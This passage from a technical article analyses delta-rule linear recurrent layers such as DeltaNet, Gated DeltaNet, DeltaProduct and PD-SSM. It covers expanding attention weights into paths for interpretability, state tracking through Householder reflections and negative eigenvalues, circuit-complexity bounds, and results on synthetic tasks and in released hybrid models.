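| Token 2 reading token 2 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| Token 3 reading token 1 | -0.48 | -0.346 |
| Token 3 reading token 2 | 0.36 | -0.168 |

The weight of token 1 at token 3 changes even though the keys and queries of both tokens stay the same. The path through both heads also changes, from -0.648 to -0.830.

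In a text of n tokens, changing the key at position j affects the j(n - j + 1) entries with i ≤ j ≤ t. For the 500th of 1,000 tokens, that is 250,500 entries, or about half the table. In ordinary attention, the same change would affect 501 scores. The softmax would then rescale the other weights in each of those 501 rows by a common factor, leaving the ratios between them unchanged.

Expanding the second layer's weights into paths through the first layer quickly becomes impossible. With 12 heads in the first layer, the residual stream entering the second is a sum of 13 parts, the embedding and one output per head. A link multiplies two residual vectors, so it has 13² = 169 terms, the same number as a second-layer attention score in a transformer. A chain through three keys has four links, so it has 169^4, or about 816 million, terms. Expanding the links individually is still manageable. A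 write followed by ten more tokens has 66 links of 169 terms each, or 11,154 terms in total.

These counts apply when the first layer's tables are held fixed. If the tables also vary with the input, the degree of the polynomial grows roughly with the square of the distance between tokens. Between the first and the tenth token, a weight has degree 20 in the first layer and up to 258 in the second.

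Some compositions remain simple enough to read from the weights. Elhage and colleagues found that two-layer transformers use K-composition to build induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. A head in the first layer copies information from each token to the next. A head in the second layer uses this information as its key, so it can find an earlier occurrence of the current token and return the token that followed it.

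If a text contains "Aunt Sally", later "Aunt Mary", and finally "Aunt" again, a softmax induction head that matches both earlier places equally well would divide its attention between Sally and Mary. In DeltaNet, the second layer would store Sally's value under the key for "Aunt" and then Mary's value under the same key. At full write strength, and if the keys for the other words are orthogonal to the key for "Aunt", the last "Aunt" retrieves only Mary. The weights that make induction possible therefore also make each new continuation overwrite the previous one, and this can be read from W_KK without running the network on any input.

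Elhage and colleagues also measure composition directly from the weights. For K-composition, they divide the size of W_QK W_OV, where W_OV belongs to the earlier head, by the sizes of the two factors. Replacing W_QK with W_KK would give a score for how strongly an earlier head can influence what a later head erases. In a real layer, this score would be only a rough guide, because the keys are not linear in the residual stream.

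### Parts of real layers that break the polynomial

The simplified layer leaves out several components, which Yang and colleagues describe in their papers on DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet. The module *olmo_core.nn.attention.recurrent* in OLMo-core, a library for training language models, implements a working Gated DeltaNet layer.

| Component | Where it occurs | Effect on the formula |
|---|---|---|
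| Short convolution | After the query, key and value projections in both layers, four tokens wide by default in OLMo-core | The weight remains a polynomial, but each key depends on several tokens |
| SiLU | On queries and keys in both layers, and on values in Gated DeltaNet | Keys, queries and values are no longer linear in the residual stream |
| Key and query normalization | Division by Euclidean length in both layers | The polynomial becomes a ratio |
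| Input-dependent gates | A sigmoid for β in both layers, and a decay in Gated DeltaNet | Each token contributes factors that are not polynomials |
| Output normalization and gate | Normalization in both layers, with a SiLU gate in Gated DeltaNet | The total output rescales every contribution, and the gate rescales each channel |

Normalization does little damage. A key in the middle of a chain occurs twice, so its square root cancels:

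k_j k_j^T = W_K x_j x_j^T W_K^T / (x_j^T W_KK x_j)

The overlap of two normalized keys is the entry for the pair of words divided by the square roots of the entries for each word with itself. The denominator therefore contains the same matrix W_KK as the numerator.

The convolution alone is linear, so the weight remains polynomial. But if each key mixes four tokens, a link between two keys involves 16 pairs of tokens, and ten different matrices of the form W_K^T F_a F_b W_K replace W_KK, where F_a is the diagonal matrix of filter weights for the token a places back. The convolution can also provide the shift that an induction head needs, so a delta-rule layer may not need an earlier head to provide it.

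In Gated DeltaNet, the gates β and decay depend on the current token's residual vector without a convolution, so in a first layer each can be read as a table with one number per vocabulary token. OLMo-core doubles the sigmoid by default, so β ranges up to 2. It also allows several value heads to share keys and queries while each has its own β and decay. These heads have the same W_KK but different tables, and each counts separately in H.

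SiLU is the more serious obstacle because it acts on each channel of a key separately, between the projection and the overlap. As a result, no fixed matrix gives the overlap of two keys as a bilinear function of the residual stream. In a first layer without convolutions, one could still compute a table of overlaps for every pair of tokens. With a convolution four tokens wide, the table would need an entry for every pair of four-token sequences.

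SiLU and the output gate also affect what a path carries. Let Z_i be the diagonal matrix of sigmoid values that reproduces SiLU at token i, and let G_t contain the gate and the normalization factor at token t. Leaving the convolution aside, a path from i to t through one head of Gated DeltaNet then carries

a_(t,i) W_O G_t Z_i W_V x_i

If Z_i and G_t are frozen too, there are still (1 + H)^L paths, but the matrix between the token and the output now differs for every pair of positions. The product W_O W_V alone no longer describes the head, so an analyst has to take part of the explanation from the recorded run instead of the weights.

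The normalization at the start of each layer is a smaller problem, and transformers have it too. Elhage and colleagues note that it can be merged into the neighbouring weights, except for a variable scaling factor. TransformerLens turns off this merging for Qwen3.5, so anyone comparing weights across layers must account for the learned scaling separately.

### Is it legitimate to freeze the keys?

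One objection is that freezing the keys leaves out the computation that needs explaining. DeltaNet differs from additive linear attention because its keys determine what the memory loses. An analysis that takes the keys as given can show that v_1 enters the output with a weight of -0.48, but not what in the text caused the layer to subtract it.

Kamath and colleagues make the same criticism of Anthropic's earlier attribution graphs for transformers, which trace how features influence each other while the attention patterns stay frozen. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph showed a strong connection from the first "Sally" to the prediction, but not why the model had attended to that word. Kamath and colleagues report that for many prompts the computation depended mainly on this missing step,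 which left the graphs useless. The small transformers that Elhage and colleagues studied also support the criticism, because induction in them depended on K-composition, which frozen patterns hide.

Researchers usually defend freezing the keys by noting that path analysis of transformers has always frozen the attention patterns and has still been productive. Freezing the keys likewise separates what a head moves from where it reads from. It also keeps the delta rule's subtraction of old values in the analysis. This subtraction is linear in the old value, so the frozen analysis captures its full effect and omits only what caused it.

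This reply is convincing only if the frozen part can be explained afterwards, which is at least partly possible for transformers. Kamath and colleagues write the residual stream at the query and key positions as sums of features and multiply them out, which splits the attention score into contributions from pairs of features. In the example, the heads that retrieved "Sally" responded both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. Removing the aunt-and-uncle features from the keys of selected heads made the model stop repeating "Sally" and predict generic names for an aunt.

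Kamath and colleagues expect the basic idea to extend to all common attention architectures. In DeltaNet it extends to the links, since an overlap between two keys is also a product of two residual vectors once linear approximations replace SiLU and the normalization. DeltaNet and transformers differ in how the links determine the weights. A transformer applies a softmax to one row of scores, so raising one token's score always raises its weight and lowers the others, and the order of the tokens has no further effect. Kamath and colleagues already list this competition between positions as a limitation of their method.

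A delta-rule layer inverts a matrix that contains every link between the keys. A stronger link can raise or lower the weight of an earlier token, depending on the order of the keys in between. With the keys (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), for example, the link between tokens 2 and 3 raises the weight of token 1 from -0.48 to 0. Without the inverse, a list of the strongest feature pairs in each link would not show whether the link raises or lowers that weight.

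The parallel between the two architectures is therefore close for the information a head moves, but much weaker for which tokens it reads from. Freezing the table is exact in both as long as only the values change. If a word changes, its key changes too, which makes the frozen table wrong for every pair of tokens that spans the word. In a transformer, the other scores in that layer would stay correct.

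Experiments could recover some of what freezing hides. The key appears in both the write and the transition matrix, so a researcher could change a feature of the key in only one of them to test whether it matters as an address or for erasing. These experiments would also need to account for the other heads, which can compensate for the change. In the transformer experiment, some heads made up for the ones that Kamath and colleagues had altered, and when the patterns of all other heads were frozen, fewer than half as many alterations were enough for the same effect. Another option is to freeze nothing. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this by passing credit back to keys, queries and gates as well as values.

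## What non-commuting transitions add to state tracking

The order dependence that makes DeltaNet hard to expand into readable paths also lets a single layer track a system through updates whose order matters, such as the swaps in a shell game or lines of code that change a variable. Layers with diagonal decays need more depth to do this, and for some systems no fixed depth seems to be enough.

### Three cups

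Three cups stand in a row, with a ball under the first. Token A swaps the first and second cups, and token B swaps the second and third. After A and then B, the ball is in position 3. After B and then A, it is in position 2, because B left the ball where it was.

In a group word problem, the model reads a sequence of operations and must output their combined effect after each one. The operations come from a group, which is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as S_n, the set of all rearrangements of n objects. S_3 has six elements and S_5 has 120. S_2 has only two, "swap" and "leave alone", so its word problem amounts to parity, or whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even. Harder cases matter in practice. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* that many tasks, such as tracking chess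 moves or evaluating code, are at least as hard as the word problem for S_5.

Let the row vector (1, 0, 0) stand for a ball in position 1. The matrix for A exchanges the first two coordinates:

M_A = I - 2 v_A v_A^T,  v_A = (e_1 - e_2)/√2 = (1, -1, 0)/√2

Here e_1 and e_2 are the first two coordinate vectors. This is a Householder matrix with β = 2, a reflection in the plane where the first two coordinates are equal. The matrix for B has the same form, with v_B = (0, 1, -1)/√2. Multiplying in the order of the text gives

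(1, 0, 0) M_A M_B = (0, 1, 0) M_B = (0, 0, 1)

(1, 0, 0) M_B M_A = (1, 0, 0) M_A = (0, 1, 0)

One DeltaNet layer can therefore track the ball. The first token stores a value for the ball, with (1, 0, 0) as its key. Each swap token has β = 2, the key v_A or v_B, and a value of zero, so it writes nothing new and only multiplies the state by its transition matrix. A query for position 3 returns the ball's value exactly when the ball is there. If the layer first stores a different value under each of the three position keys, the state records the whole arrangement of the cups.

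The chains from the earlier sections show where the answer comes from. After A and B, four chains lead from the stored ball to a query for position 3. The direct chain is zero, and so are the two chains through a single key. The chain through both keys is

β_A β_B (e_1^T v_A)(v_A^T v_B)(v_B^T e_3) = 4 × (1/√2) × (-1/2) × (-1/√2) = 1

When B comes before A, this chain is also zero, so the one chain that depends on the order determines the entire answer. An approximation that kept only the shorter chains would fail to track the ball.

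### What commuting transitions can do

Suppose that a layer's transitions all commute and that it keeps one state for each of the six arrangements. A swap never turns two different arrangements into the same one, so each swap token merely shuffles the six states among themselves. Their mean m therefore stays where it is. If a token changes the state from S to S D + B, where D is its transition and B its write, then m = m D + B, and subtracting the two equations gives

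S_new - m = (S_old - m) D

The state, measured from the mean, changes only by multiplication. Since D_A D_B = D_B D_A, the layer ends in the same state whether A or B comes first. The final arrangement of the cups depends on that order, so no single layer of this kind can track them.

The argument depends on the layer having a limited set of states, because otherwise a single channel is enough. The channel can hold a number h that starts at the ball's position. A replaces h with -h, and B replaces it with 2 - h. Both updates multiply h by -1, so their transitions commute, and the remainder of h after division by 3 always gives the ball's position (with 0 standing for position 3). But h grows by 2 each time the text repeats A and B. Starting from 1, h reaches 2,001 after 1,000 repetitions, and the output stage has to find the remainder of an ever larger number. Grazzi and colleagues describe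 the same problem for parity. A layer could count the ones in its input, but the count would need log_2(t + 1) bits after t tokens, and the remainder is a periodic function with jumps, which networks find difficult to learn.

Theorems in this area therefore need an assumption about how precisely a model stores its numbers. A common one is that the number of bits is fixed, however long the text. Another is that it grows with the logarithm of the text's length, which is enough for counting.

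Stacking layers makes commuting transitions more capable, because the transitions in one layer can depend on the state of the layer below. But Grazzi and colleagues proved that, with fixed precision and any fixed number of layers, a model can count modulo m, where m is not a power of two, only if some layer has a product of transition matrices with a non-real eigenvalue. Products of real diagonal matrices have only real eigenvalues, so a stack with real diagonal decays can't count modulo 3. It therefore can't solve the word problem for S_3, because a model that solves it can count modulo 3 by reading the same three-way rotation of the cups repeatedly. More generally, if an odd prime p divides the size of a group, the group contains an operation that first returns to the start after p repetitions. Such a stack can therefore track a group only if the group's size is a power of two, which excludes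 S_3, S_4 and S_5.

Powers of two are an exception because one layer's sign flips can control another's. For example, two layers can count modulo 4 if the first flips its sign at every token and the second flips whenever the first returns to its starting value.

Complex decays remove the obstacle. A complex decay of size 1 rotates a plane, and rotations of the same plane commute. Two layers with such decays can follow the three cups. The first layer flips its sign at every swap. The second stores the growing number from the one-channel solution as an angle, at 120 degrees per unit, so it never needs more digits. Swap A leaves this angle unchanged, and swap B turns it by 240 degrees in the direction given by the first layer's sign. The second layer's transitions still commute, but the one it applies for B depends on the earlier swaps.

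This works because S_3 can be built up from commutative groups, a property called solvability. S_4 is also solvable, but S_5 and A_5 are not. A_5 is the group of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that can be made with an even number of swaps. Adding a fixed number of commuting layers does not seem to help with groups that are not solvable.

### Why β has to exceed 1

Non-commuting transitions are not sufficient either. The original DeltaNet keeps β between 0 and 1, where its transitions already fail to commute, but a swap requires β = 2. With the key v_A and β = 1, the layer averages the first two positions instead of exchanging them:

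(1, 0, 0) → (0.5, 0.5, 0)

Applying B at β = 1 then gives (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), whereas applying B before A gives (0.5, 0.5, 0). The order still matters, but the layer no longer records a single position for the ball.

Parity is the simplest task that shows this limit. Let every 1 in the input have the same key k, the same value v and β = 2, and let every 0 have β = 0. Each write then overshoots its target, so over a run of ones the state goes 2v, 0, 2v, 0 and so on, alternating as parity does. With β = 0.5 for each 1, the state instead goes 0.5v, 0.75v, 0.875v and so on, approaching v.

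Grazzi and colleagues generalized this observation. At fixed precision, and with any fixed number of layers, a linear recurrent network can solve parity for inputs of every length only if some transition matrix has an eigenvalue that is negative or not real. The proof for one layer uses an input made up entirely of ones. If all eigenvalues are real and non-negative, each part of the state eventually settles or grows in one direction, so at fixed precision the output stops changing, while the correct answer keeps alternating. In DeltaNet the eigenvalue along the key is 1 - β, so the condition requires β above 1.

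Doubling the sigmoid that produces β fixes this by extending the eigenvalue range from [0, 1] to [-1, 1]. This requires no extra computation. The transition matrices still cannot lengthen a vector, so the recurrence remains stable. The same change works for diagonal layers, where 2s - 1 replaces a decay s.

At β = 2, one DeltaNet layer can track any number of objects as long as each token swaps at most two of them. A single layer cannot count modulo 3 if each token adds one to the count, because its transition is a Householder matrix, which is symmetric and so has only real eigenvalues. However, two different reflections in a row make a rotation by twice the angle between their mirrors, and a rotation can have complex eigenvalues. A model could therefore produce a rotation either by spreading the reflections over several tokens and using another layer to coordinate them, or by performing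 several reflections at each token.

### Adding layers or adding updates

Grazzi and colleagues showed that two DeltaNet layers can count modulo any number. *DeltaProduct* (Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025) extended this to the dihedral groups. The dihedral group D_m contains the rotations and reflections that leave a regular m-sided polygon looking the same, and D_3 is equivalent to S_3.

In the first layer of their construction, one head records whether the number of rotations so far is odd or even, and the other does the same for reflections. The second layer stores a point in a plane and applies exactly one reflection per token, even if the token calls for a rotation. The parity of the rotations helps choose which reflection to apply, and the parity of the reflections determines how to read the result. Two layers can therefore follow the three cups even when a single token moves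 all of them.

DeltaProduct, the architecture that Siems and colleagues proposed in the same work, takes the other route. For each token it computes n_h keys, values and write strengths, each with separate weights, and applies the delta rule n_h times before reading the state:

S ← S (I - β_(t,j) k_(t,j) k_(t,j)^T) + β_(t,j) v_(t,j) k_(t,j)^T,  j = 1, …, n_h

The transition for one token is now a product of n_h generalized Householder matrices, and n_h = 1 gives DeltaNet. If we view the delta rule as gradient descent, the layer takes n_h steps per token instead of one. If all the keys of a token are the same, the product reduces to a single Householder matrix, and if they are orthogonal, it remains symmetric. Only keys at other angles can produce a rotation.

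With β = 2, n reflections are enough to build any rotation or reflection in n dimensions, by the Cartan–Dieudonné theorem. Rearranging n objects takes at most n - 1 swaps, so one DeltaProduct layer with n_h = n - 1 can solve the word problem for S_n. Each factor has norm at most 1, so the product does too. But the recurrence takes n_h times as many steps, and its training time grows in proportion.

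In principle, more layers can replace the additional updates. Siems and colleagues proved that four layers with one update per token can solve the word problem for any S_n, and that three layers suffice with two or more updates. In their construction, which adapts an idea from Peng and colleagues' work on RWKV-7, early layers read a block of m tokens, where m is (n - 1)/n_h rounded up. An MLP then looks up m simpler rearrangements that together have the same effect as the block, and the last layer applies them one at a time while the model reads the next block.

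The lookup table needs 2m × (n!)^(2m) entries. For S_5 with one update per token, m is 4 and the table has about 3.4 × 10^17 entries. Two updates per token reduce this to about 830 million, and with four a single layer needs no table. A four-layer DeltaNet can therefore track state in S_5 in theory, but training is unlikely to find this solution.

RWKV-7 can track more than rearrangements. With four layers, it can recognize any regular language, meaning any pattern that a machine with a fixed number of states can check, even if the machine's updates cannot be undone. The proof uses transitions that copy one coordinate over another. Such a matrix can lengthen a vector by a factor of √2, so RWKV-7 lacks the stability guarantee that DeltaProduct has. Gated DeltaProduct can also recognize every regular language, but the number of layers it needs depends on the language.

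### Where the architectures stand in complexity theory

Circuit complexity sorts problems by the circuits that can solve them as the input grows. Three classes matter here, and in each the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the length of the input:

- TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve, using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates with any number of inputs.
- NC1 contains the problems that circuits with a bounded number of inputs per gate can solve, if the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length.
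- PNC1 contains the yes-or-no problems that a circuit of logarithmic depth can decide by adding, subtracting and multiplying integers and checking whether the result is positive.

Each class contains the one before it, but nobody has proved that any two of them differ. Every separation between architectures in this part of the theory therefore depends on the assumption that they do.

In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024), Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal showed that models with diagonal transitions, including Mamba, are in TC0, as are transformers. Their result assumes a fixed number of layers and precision that grows with the logarithm of the text length. The word problem for S_5 is complete for NC1, so a TC0 solution to it would yield one for every problem in NC1. If diagonal layers could solve it under these assumptions, TC0 and NC1 would therefore be the same class. The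 result does not rule out solving the word problems for S_3 or S_4. It is also consistent with the growing number h in the cup game, because storing h takes only logarithmically many bits.

DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues can solve the S_5 problem, so it lies outside TC0 if TC0 and NC1 differ. In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) proved that every linear recurrent network stays within PNC1, whatever its transitions, even if its precision grows polynomially with the sequence length. They also showed that four layers of DeltaNet or RWKV-7 can solve a PNC1-complete problem. The input is a sequence of 3-by-3 matrices with entries -1, 0 and 1, and the task is to decide whether a particular entry of their product is positive. PD-SSM, a recurrent layer whose transitions only reroute and rescale channels, can solve the S_5 problem but stays within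 NC1.

The last two classes differ more in arithmetic than in state tracking. Tracking a system with a fixed, finite number of states is already in NC1. The entries in a product of integer matrices can keep growing as more matrices are multiplied, so no fixed, finite set of states can represent the product.

For DeltaNet, this result applies to a more permissive layer than the one people train, because the proof uses keys that do not have length one. One step uses β = 2 and a key of squared length 2, so the eigenvalue along the key is 1 - 4 = -3. In a trained DeltaNet, normalized keys and the limit on β keep this eigenvalue at -1 or above, and multiplication cannot make the state grow. A version for normalized keys looks possible, because Grazzi and colleagues proved that products of Householder-type matrices with eigenvalues in [-1, 1] can represent any matrix of norm at most 1, and shrinking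 every matrix in the sequence by the same factor does not change the sign of the answer. But this version would need its own proof, and its state would shrink exponentially, soon becoming too small for ordinary hardware to represent.

The construction is also far from anything a model could learn. It combines the input matrices in groups of 78 and computes each group's product in 694 delta-rule steps. An MLP chooses these steps by looking up the last 1,404 tokens in a table that would need more than 10^670 entries.

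The upper bound matters in practice because circuits for PNC1 are only slightly deeper than circuits for NC1. Merrill and colleagues estimate the extra factor in depth at about 3 for texts of 64,000 to 1 million tokens, and conclude that linear recurrent networks are nearly as easy to parallelize as transformers. Nonlinear recurrent networks can solve harder problems, but probably can't be parallelized as well.

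### Tests on synthetic tasks

Grazzi and colleagues tested both the range of the eigenvalues and the form of the transitions. They trained models on sequences of 3 to 40 tokens and evaluated them on sequences of 40 to 256. Each score in the table is the best of three runs, where 1 is perfect accuracy and 0 is chance accuracy. mLSTM is a linear recurrent network with diagonal decays, and sLSTM is a nonlinear one.

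| Model | Eigenvalues | Parity | Modular arithmetic | Modular arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | – | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.067 |
| mLSTM | – | 0.087 | 0.040 | 0.114 |
| sLSTM | – | 1.000 | 0.787 | 0.178 |
| Mamba | [0, 1] | 0.000 | 0.095 | 0.123 |
| Mamba | [-1, 1] | 1.000 | 0.241 | 0.116 |
| DeltaNet | [0, 1] | 0.017 | 0.314 | 0.194 |
| DeltaNet | [-1, 1] | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.260 |

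For parity, only the eigenvalue range of the transitions matters. Mamba's transitions commute, yet it solves parity once their eigenvalues can be negative. DeltaNet fails without negative eigenvalues, even though its transitions don't commute. Modular arithmetic without brackets requires both negative eigenvalues and non-commuting transitions. Allowing negative eigenvalues raises Mamba's score on this task to only 0.241, compared with 0.971 for DeltaNet. Every model did poorly on modular arithmetic with brackets, which is a context-free language that requires unbounded memory and falls outside the theorems.

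The same study used S_5 to test the prediction about swaps. When the input contained only swaps and the identity, a single DeltaNet layer with the extended range learned the task fully. Swaps can generate every element of S_5, so the model still had to distinguish all 120 arrangements. With the original range, even five layers generalized only slightly beyond the training length. Rearrangements of three objects were harder for all models, but five DeltaNet layers with the extended range still generalized well. On the unrestricted problem, no model got whole sequences right beyond about 30 tokens.

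Spreading each rearrangement over four tokens helped considerably. A five-layer model with the extended range then worked on sequences of up to about 200 tokens, or 50 rearrangements. The theory predicts this improvement, since four tokens let a layer apply four reflections per rearrangement. Mamba did poorly in all of these versions, with either range.

DeltaProduct makes those extra reflections part of the architecture. Siems and colleagues trained models on sequences of 128 rearrangements and tested them on up to 512. They varied either the number of updates per token in a single layer or the number of layers with one update each:

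| Group | Elements | Updates per token predicted for one layer | Updates per token needed in one layer | Layers needed with one update per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S_3 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| S_4 | 24 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| A_5 | 60 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| S_5 | 120 | 4 | 4 | More than 10 |

The fourth column gives the number of updates at which a single layer worked reliably beyond the training length. The last column gives the number of layers needed to fit sequences of the training length, which is an easier test, and the deeper models generalized less well to longer sequences.

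S_4 and A_5 needed fewer updates than predicted because both can be represented as groups of rotations in three dimensions. S_4 is the group of rotations of a cube, which rearrange its four long diagonals in every possible way, and A_5 is the group of rotations of a dodecahedron. Any rotation in three dimensions is a product of two reflections, so two updates and three key dimensions are sufficient. The prediction was higher because it assumes one dimension per object and builds each rearrangement from swaps.

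The results for depth are less orderly. A_5 took three layers and S_4 took six, although A_5 is larger and not solvable. Solvability limits what diagonal layers can do, but it evidently does not predict which groups are hard for DeltaNet to learn. In theory, two layers can solve S_3 and four can solve S_5, but in these experiments the trained models needed three for S_3, and ten were not enough for S_5. Adding updates was a much more reliable way to learn these tasks than adding layers.

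With β limited to 1, DeltaProduct could not learn the task even at the training sequence length, however many updates it used. This agrees with another result of Grazzi and colleagues, that as long as every β stays below 2, each eigenvalue of a product of these matrices is either exactly 1 or smaller than 1 in absolute value. Rotating the state therefore also shrinks it, and limiting β to 1 keeps the layer far from the point where this shrinkage would be negligible.

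Merrill and colleagues trained models on the matrix-product task with up to 100 matrices and tested them with up to 300. DeltaNet, RWKV-7 and a nonlinear recurrent network were nearly perfect with plain integers. With modular arithmetic, they lost only a moderate amount of accuracy on longer inputs. Transformers and Mamba did clearly worse on both versions. In a second task, the models had to determine whether a path connects two points in a graph whose edges appear in sorted order. All of them learned it at the training lengths, but only the nonlinear network remained accurate on larger graphs. Theory also predicts this difference, again assuming that the relevant complexity classes are distinct.

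### Negative eigenvalues in released models

Olmo Hybrid, a language model with 7 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, allows negative eigenvalues. It has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the transition matrix as α_t (I - 2β_t k_t k_t^T) with β_t between 0 and 1, which is a β between 0 and 2 in the notation used so far. According to the paper, Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear do not use the extension to negative eigenvalues.

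The transitions in those three model families therefore depend on order but cannot reflect, even with decays. A diagonal matrix of positive decays times I - β k k^T with β ≤ 1 has only real, non-negative eigenvalues, because both factors are symmetric and neither has a negative eigenvalue. A stack made only of such layers could not solve parity for inputs of every length. The released models also contain attention layers, though, and the theorem does not cover mixtures. Merrill and colleagues prove that models combining attention with Gated DeltaNet layers can express some problems related to code evaluation that neither component can express alone, although their proof concerns layers with the extended range.

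Even in Olmo Hybrid, a layer can only approach a perfect reflection, because β_t is twice a sigmoid and never quite reaches 2 in exact arithmetic. A factor of -0.999 along the key requires a sigmoid input of about 7.6. If a layer applied this factor to the same direction 1,000 times, the component along that direction would shrink to about 37% of its original size, and the decay α_t would shrink it further. Trained layers can therefore track states over long stretches of text only if they learn to keep β_t close to 2 and α_t close to 1 on the relevant tokens.

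The wider range has a less clear effect on language modeling than on synthetic tasks. The most direct evidence comes from Grazzi and colleagues, who trained otherwise identical models with each range on 100 billion tokens of web text. At 340 million parameters, the wider range changed DeltaNet's Wikitext perplexity from 24.68 to 24.54 and its average accuracy on six standard benchmarks from 46.1% to 45.8%. On three tests of retrieving information from documents, the score rose from 35.2 to 37.2 on SWDE and from 28.7 to 33.1 on SQuAD, but fell from 11.8 to 6.6 on FDA. Training remained stable, though validation perplexity was slightly worse than with the narrower range. The wider range lowered DeltaNet's perplexity on code and mathematics, where Grazzi and colleagues expected state tracking to help.

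More updates per token also helped with long texts. Siems and colleagues trained DeltaProduct language models on 4,096 tokens and measured their loss on longer sequences. Performance deteriorated much less with two updates per token than with one, and hardly deteriorated with three. They attribute this to faster forgetting. DeltaNet erases only one direction per token, so clearing a head with 128 dimensions takes at least 128 tokens, while a model with three updates per token can do it in 43. If they are right, this benefit does not require state tracking.

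Olmo Hybrid shows that a model with negative eigenvalues can be trained at a much larger scale. Merrill and colleagues compared it with Olmo 3, a transformer of nearly the same size with a similar training recipe. Three quarters of Olmo 3's layers use attention restricted to a sliding window of recent tokens, and Olmo Hybrid replaces them with Gated DeltaNet layers. The hybrid reached the same accuracy on MMLU with 49% fewer training tokens, and the same loss on general web text with 35% fewer.

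On RULER, a test of long-context abilities, the hybrid scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9 when both used the same method of extending the context. The hybrid reached 85.0 with a different method, which removes the position encoding from the attention layers.

The comparison behind these gains replaces one type of layer with another, so it can't separate the effect of negative eigenvalues from those of the delta rule, the decay or recurrence in general. The results on code are weak, although code should be among the first places where better state tracking shows up. After the main phase of pretraining, Olmo Hybrid scored 17.1 on the code benchmarks and Olmo 3 scored 19.6. After further training on selected data, the hybrid led by 32.9 to 32.1, its smallest lead in any of the five main categories.

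## Whether expressivity must cost analyzability

Transitions that do not commute let a single DeltaNet layer follow the three cups, but they also split each path into a rapidly growing number of chains. A recurrence could still track state without being hard to analyze, because state tracking requires only one of two separate properties of DeltaNet's transition matrices.

### Order dependence and branching

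A layer is order-dependent if some of its transitions do not commute. It branches if a transition spreads the content of one state coordinate over several. The shell game depends on order but does not branch, because each swap moves a ball to exactly one place.

Branching is what multiplies the routes. If each coordinate feeds only one coordinate at every token, its content follows a single route however long the text is. If it feeds two, there are 1,024 routes after ten tokens. The table compares four kinds of transition, for a head with d key dimensions and m tokens between a write and a query:

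| Transition matrices | Does order matter? | Does one coordinate feed several? | Routes from the write to the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal decays | No | No | d |
| One fixed dense matrix that can be diagonalized | No | Only until the basis is changed | d^(m+1) before the change, d after it |
| PD-SSM | Yes | No | d |
| General Householder products | Yes | Yes | d^(m+1) by coordinates, 2^m as chains |

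When every token applies the same dense matrix, a change of coordinates can remove the branching. Suppose the state has two coordinates, and the matrix keeps 0.7 of each and adds 0.2 of the other. After ten tokens, each entry of the product is a sum over 512 routes. But each token simply multiplies the sum of the two coordinates by 0.9 and their difference by 0.5. If we use the sum and difference as the new coordinates, each has only one route, and ten tokens multiply the sum by 0.9^10 and the difference by 0.5^10.

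This works because every token applies the same matrix. When the transitions vary, one basis can make them all diagonal only if they all commute, as Terzić, Menet and colleagues (2025) point out in *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models*. Transitions whose order matters therefore cannot all be diagonal in the same basis, though some matrices without branching remain possible.

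Householder matrices generally branch, meaning that they spread content from one coordinate to several. For example, with β = 1 and the key (0.6, 0.8), the transition turns (1, 0) into (0.64, -0.48). Each matrix is diagonal in some basis, but that basis depends on the key.

There may also be no basis that prevents branching even if transitions are allowed to swap coordinates. One example is three tokens with β = 1 whose keys lie in a plane, no two of them parallel. Each transition projects the plane onto the line perpendicular to its key, and it avoids branching only if that line is a coordinate axis. The three keys give three different lines but a plane has only two axes, so at least one transition branches in any basis.

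### One route per coordinate in PD-SSM

Terzić and colleagues designed PD-SSM to be order-dependent without branching. Its transition matrix is A = P D, where D is a diagonal matrix of complex numbers and P contains a single 1 in each column and zeros elsewhere. They write the state as a column and multiply it from the left, so column c of A shows where the content of coordinate c goes. (With the state written as in the earlier sections, the matrix would be transposed.)

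The proof that routes never branch takes two lines. Let e_c be the vector with a 1 in coordinate c and zeros elsewhere, and let A belong to one token and B to the next:

A e_c = a e_r,  B e_r = b e_s

B A e_c = B (a e_r) = a b e_s

Column c of the product again has at most one nonzero entry, so the same holds for the product over any number of tokens. Computing the product of two such matrices takes only one multiplication per coordinate, as with diagonal matrices.

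If a layer with these transitions stored values under keys, as DeltaNet does, its effective attention weight would be

a_(t,i) = Σ_c k_(i,c) g_c q_(t,s(c))

where s(c) is the coordinate in which the route from c ends and g_c is the product of the factors along it. A layer with diagonal decays has the same formula with s(c) = c. The number of terms does not grow with distance in either case.

In a small example with three coordinates, token A sends coordinate 1 to 2 with a factor of 0.9, coordinate 2 to 3 with 0.5, and coordinate 3 to 1 with 0.8. Token B sends coordinates 1 and 2 to coordinate 1, with factors of 0.6 and 0.7, and keeps 0.9 of coordinate 3. If A comes first, content from coordinate 1 ends in coordinate 1 with a weight of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If B comes first, it ends in coordinate 2 with a weight of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The order changes both the destination and the weight, but each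 starting coordinate has only one route in either order.

The example also shows that routes can merge. After A and then B, coordinate 1 contains 0.63 of its own old content and 0.48 of coordinate 3's, and later tokens can't separate the two. Merging lets PD-SSM track systems with updates that can't be undone, such as resets. DeltaProduct can't do this with its Householder products alone, because adding two coordinates can lengthen a vector, which those products never do. Siems and colleagues note that, among matrices with a single 1 in each column, only permutations satisfy this limit on length. PD-SSM stays stable because every entry of D is smaller than 1 in absolute value.

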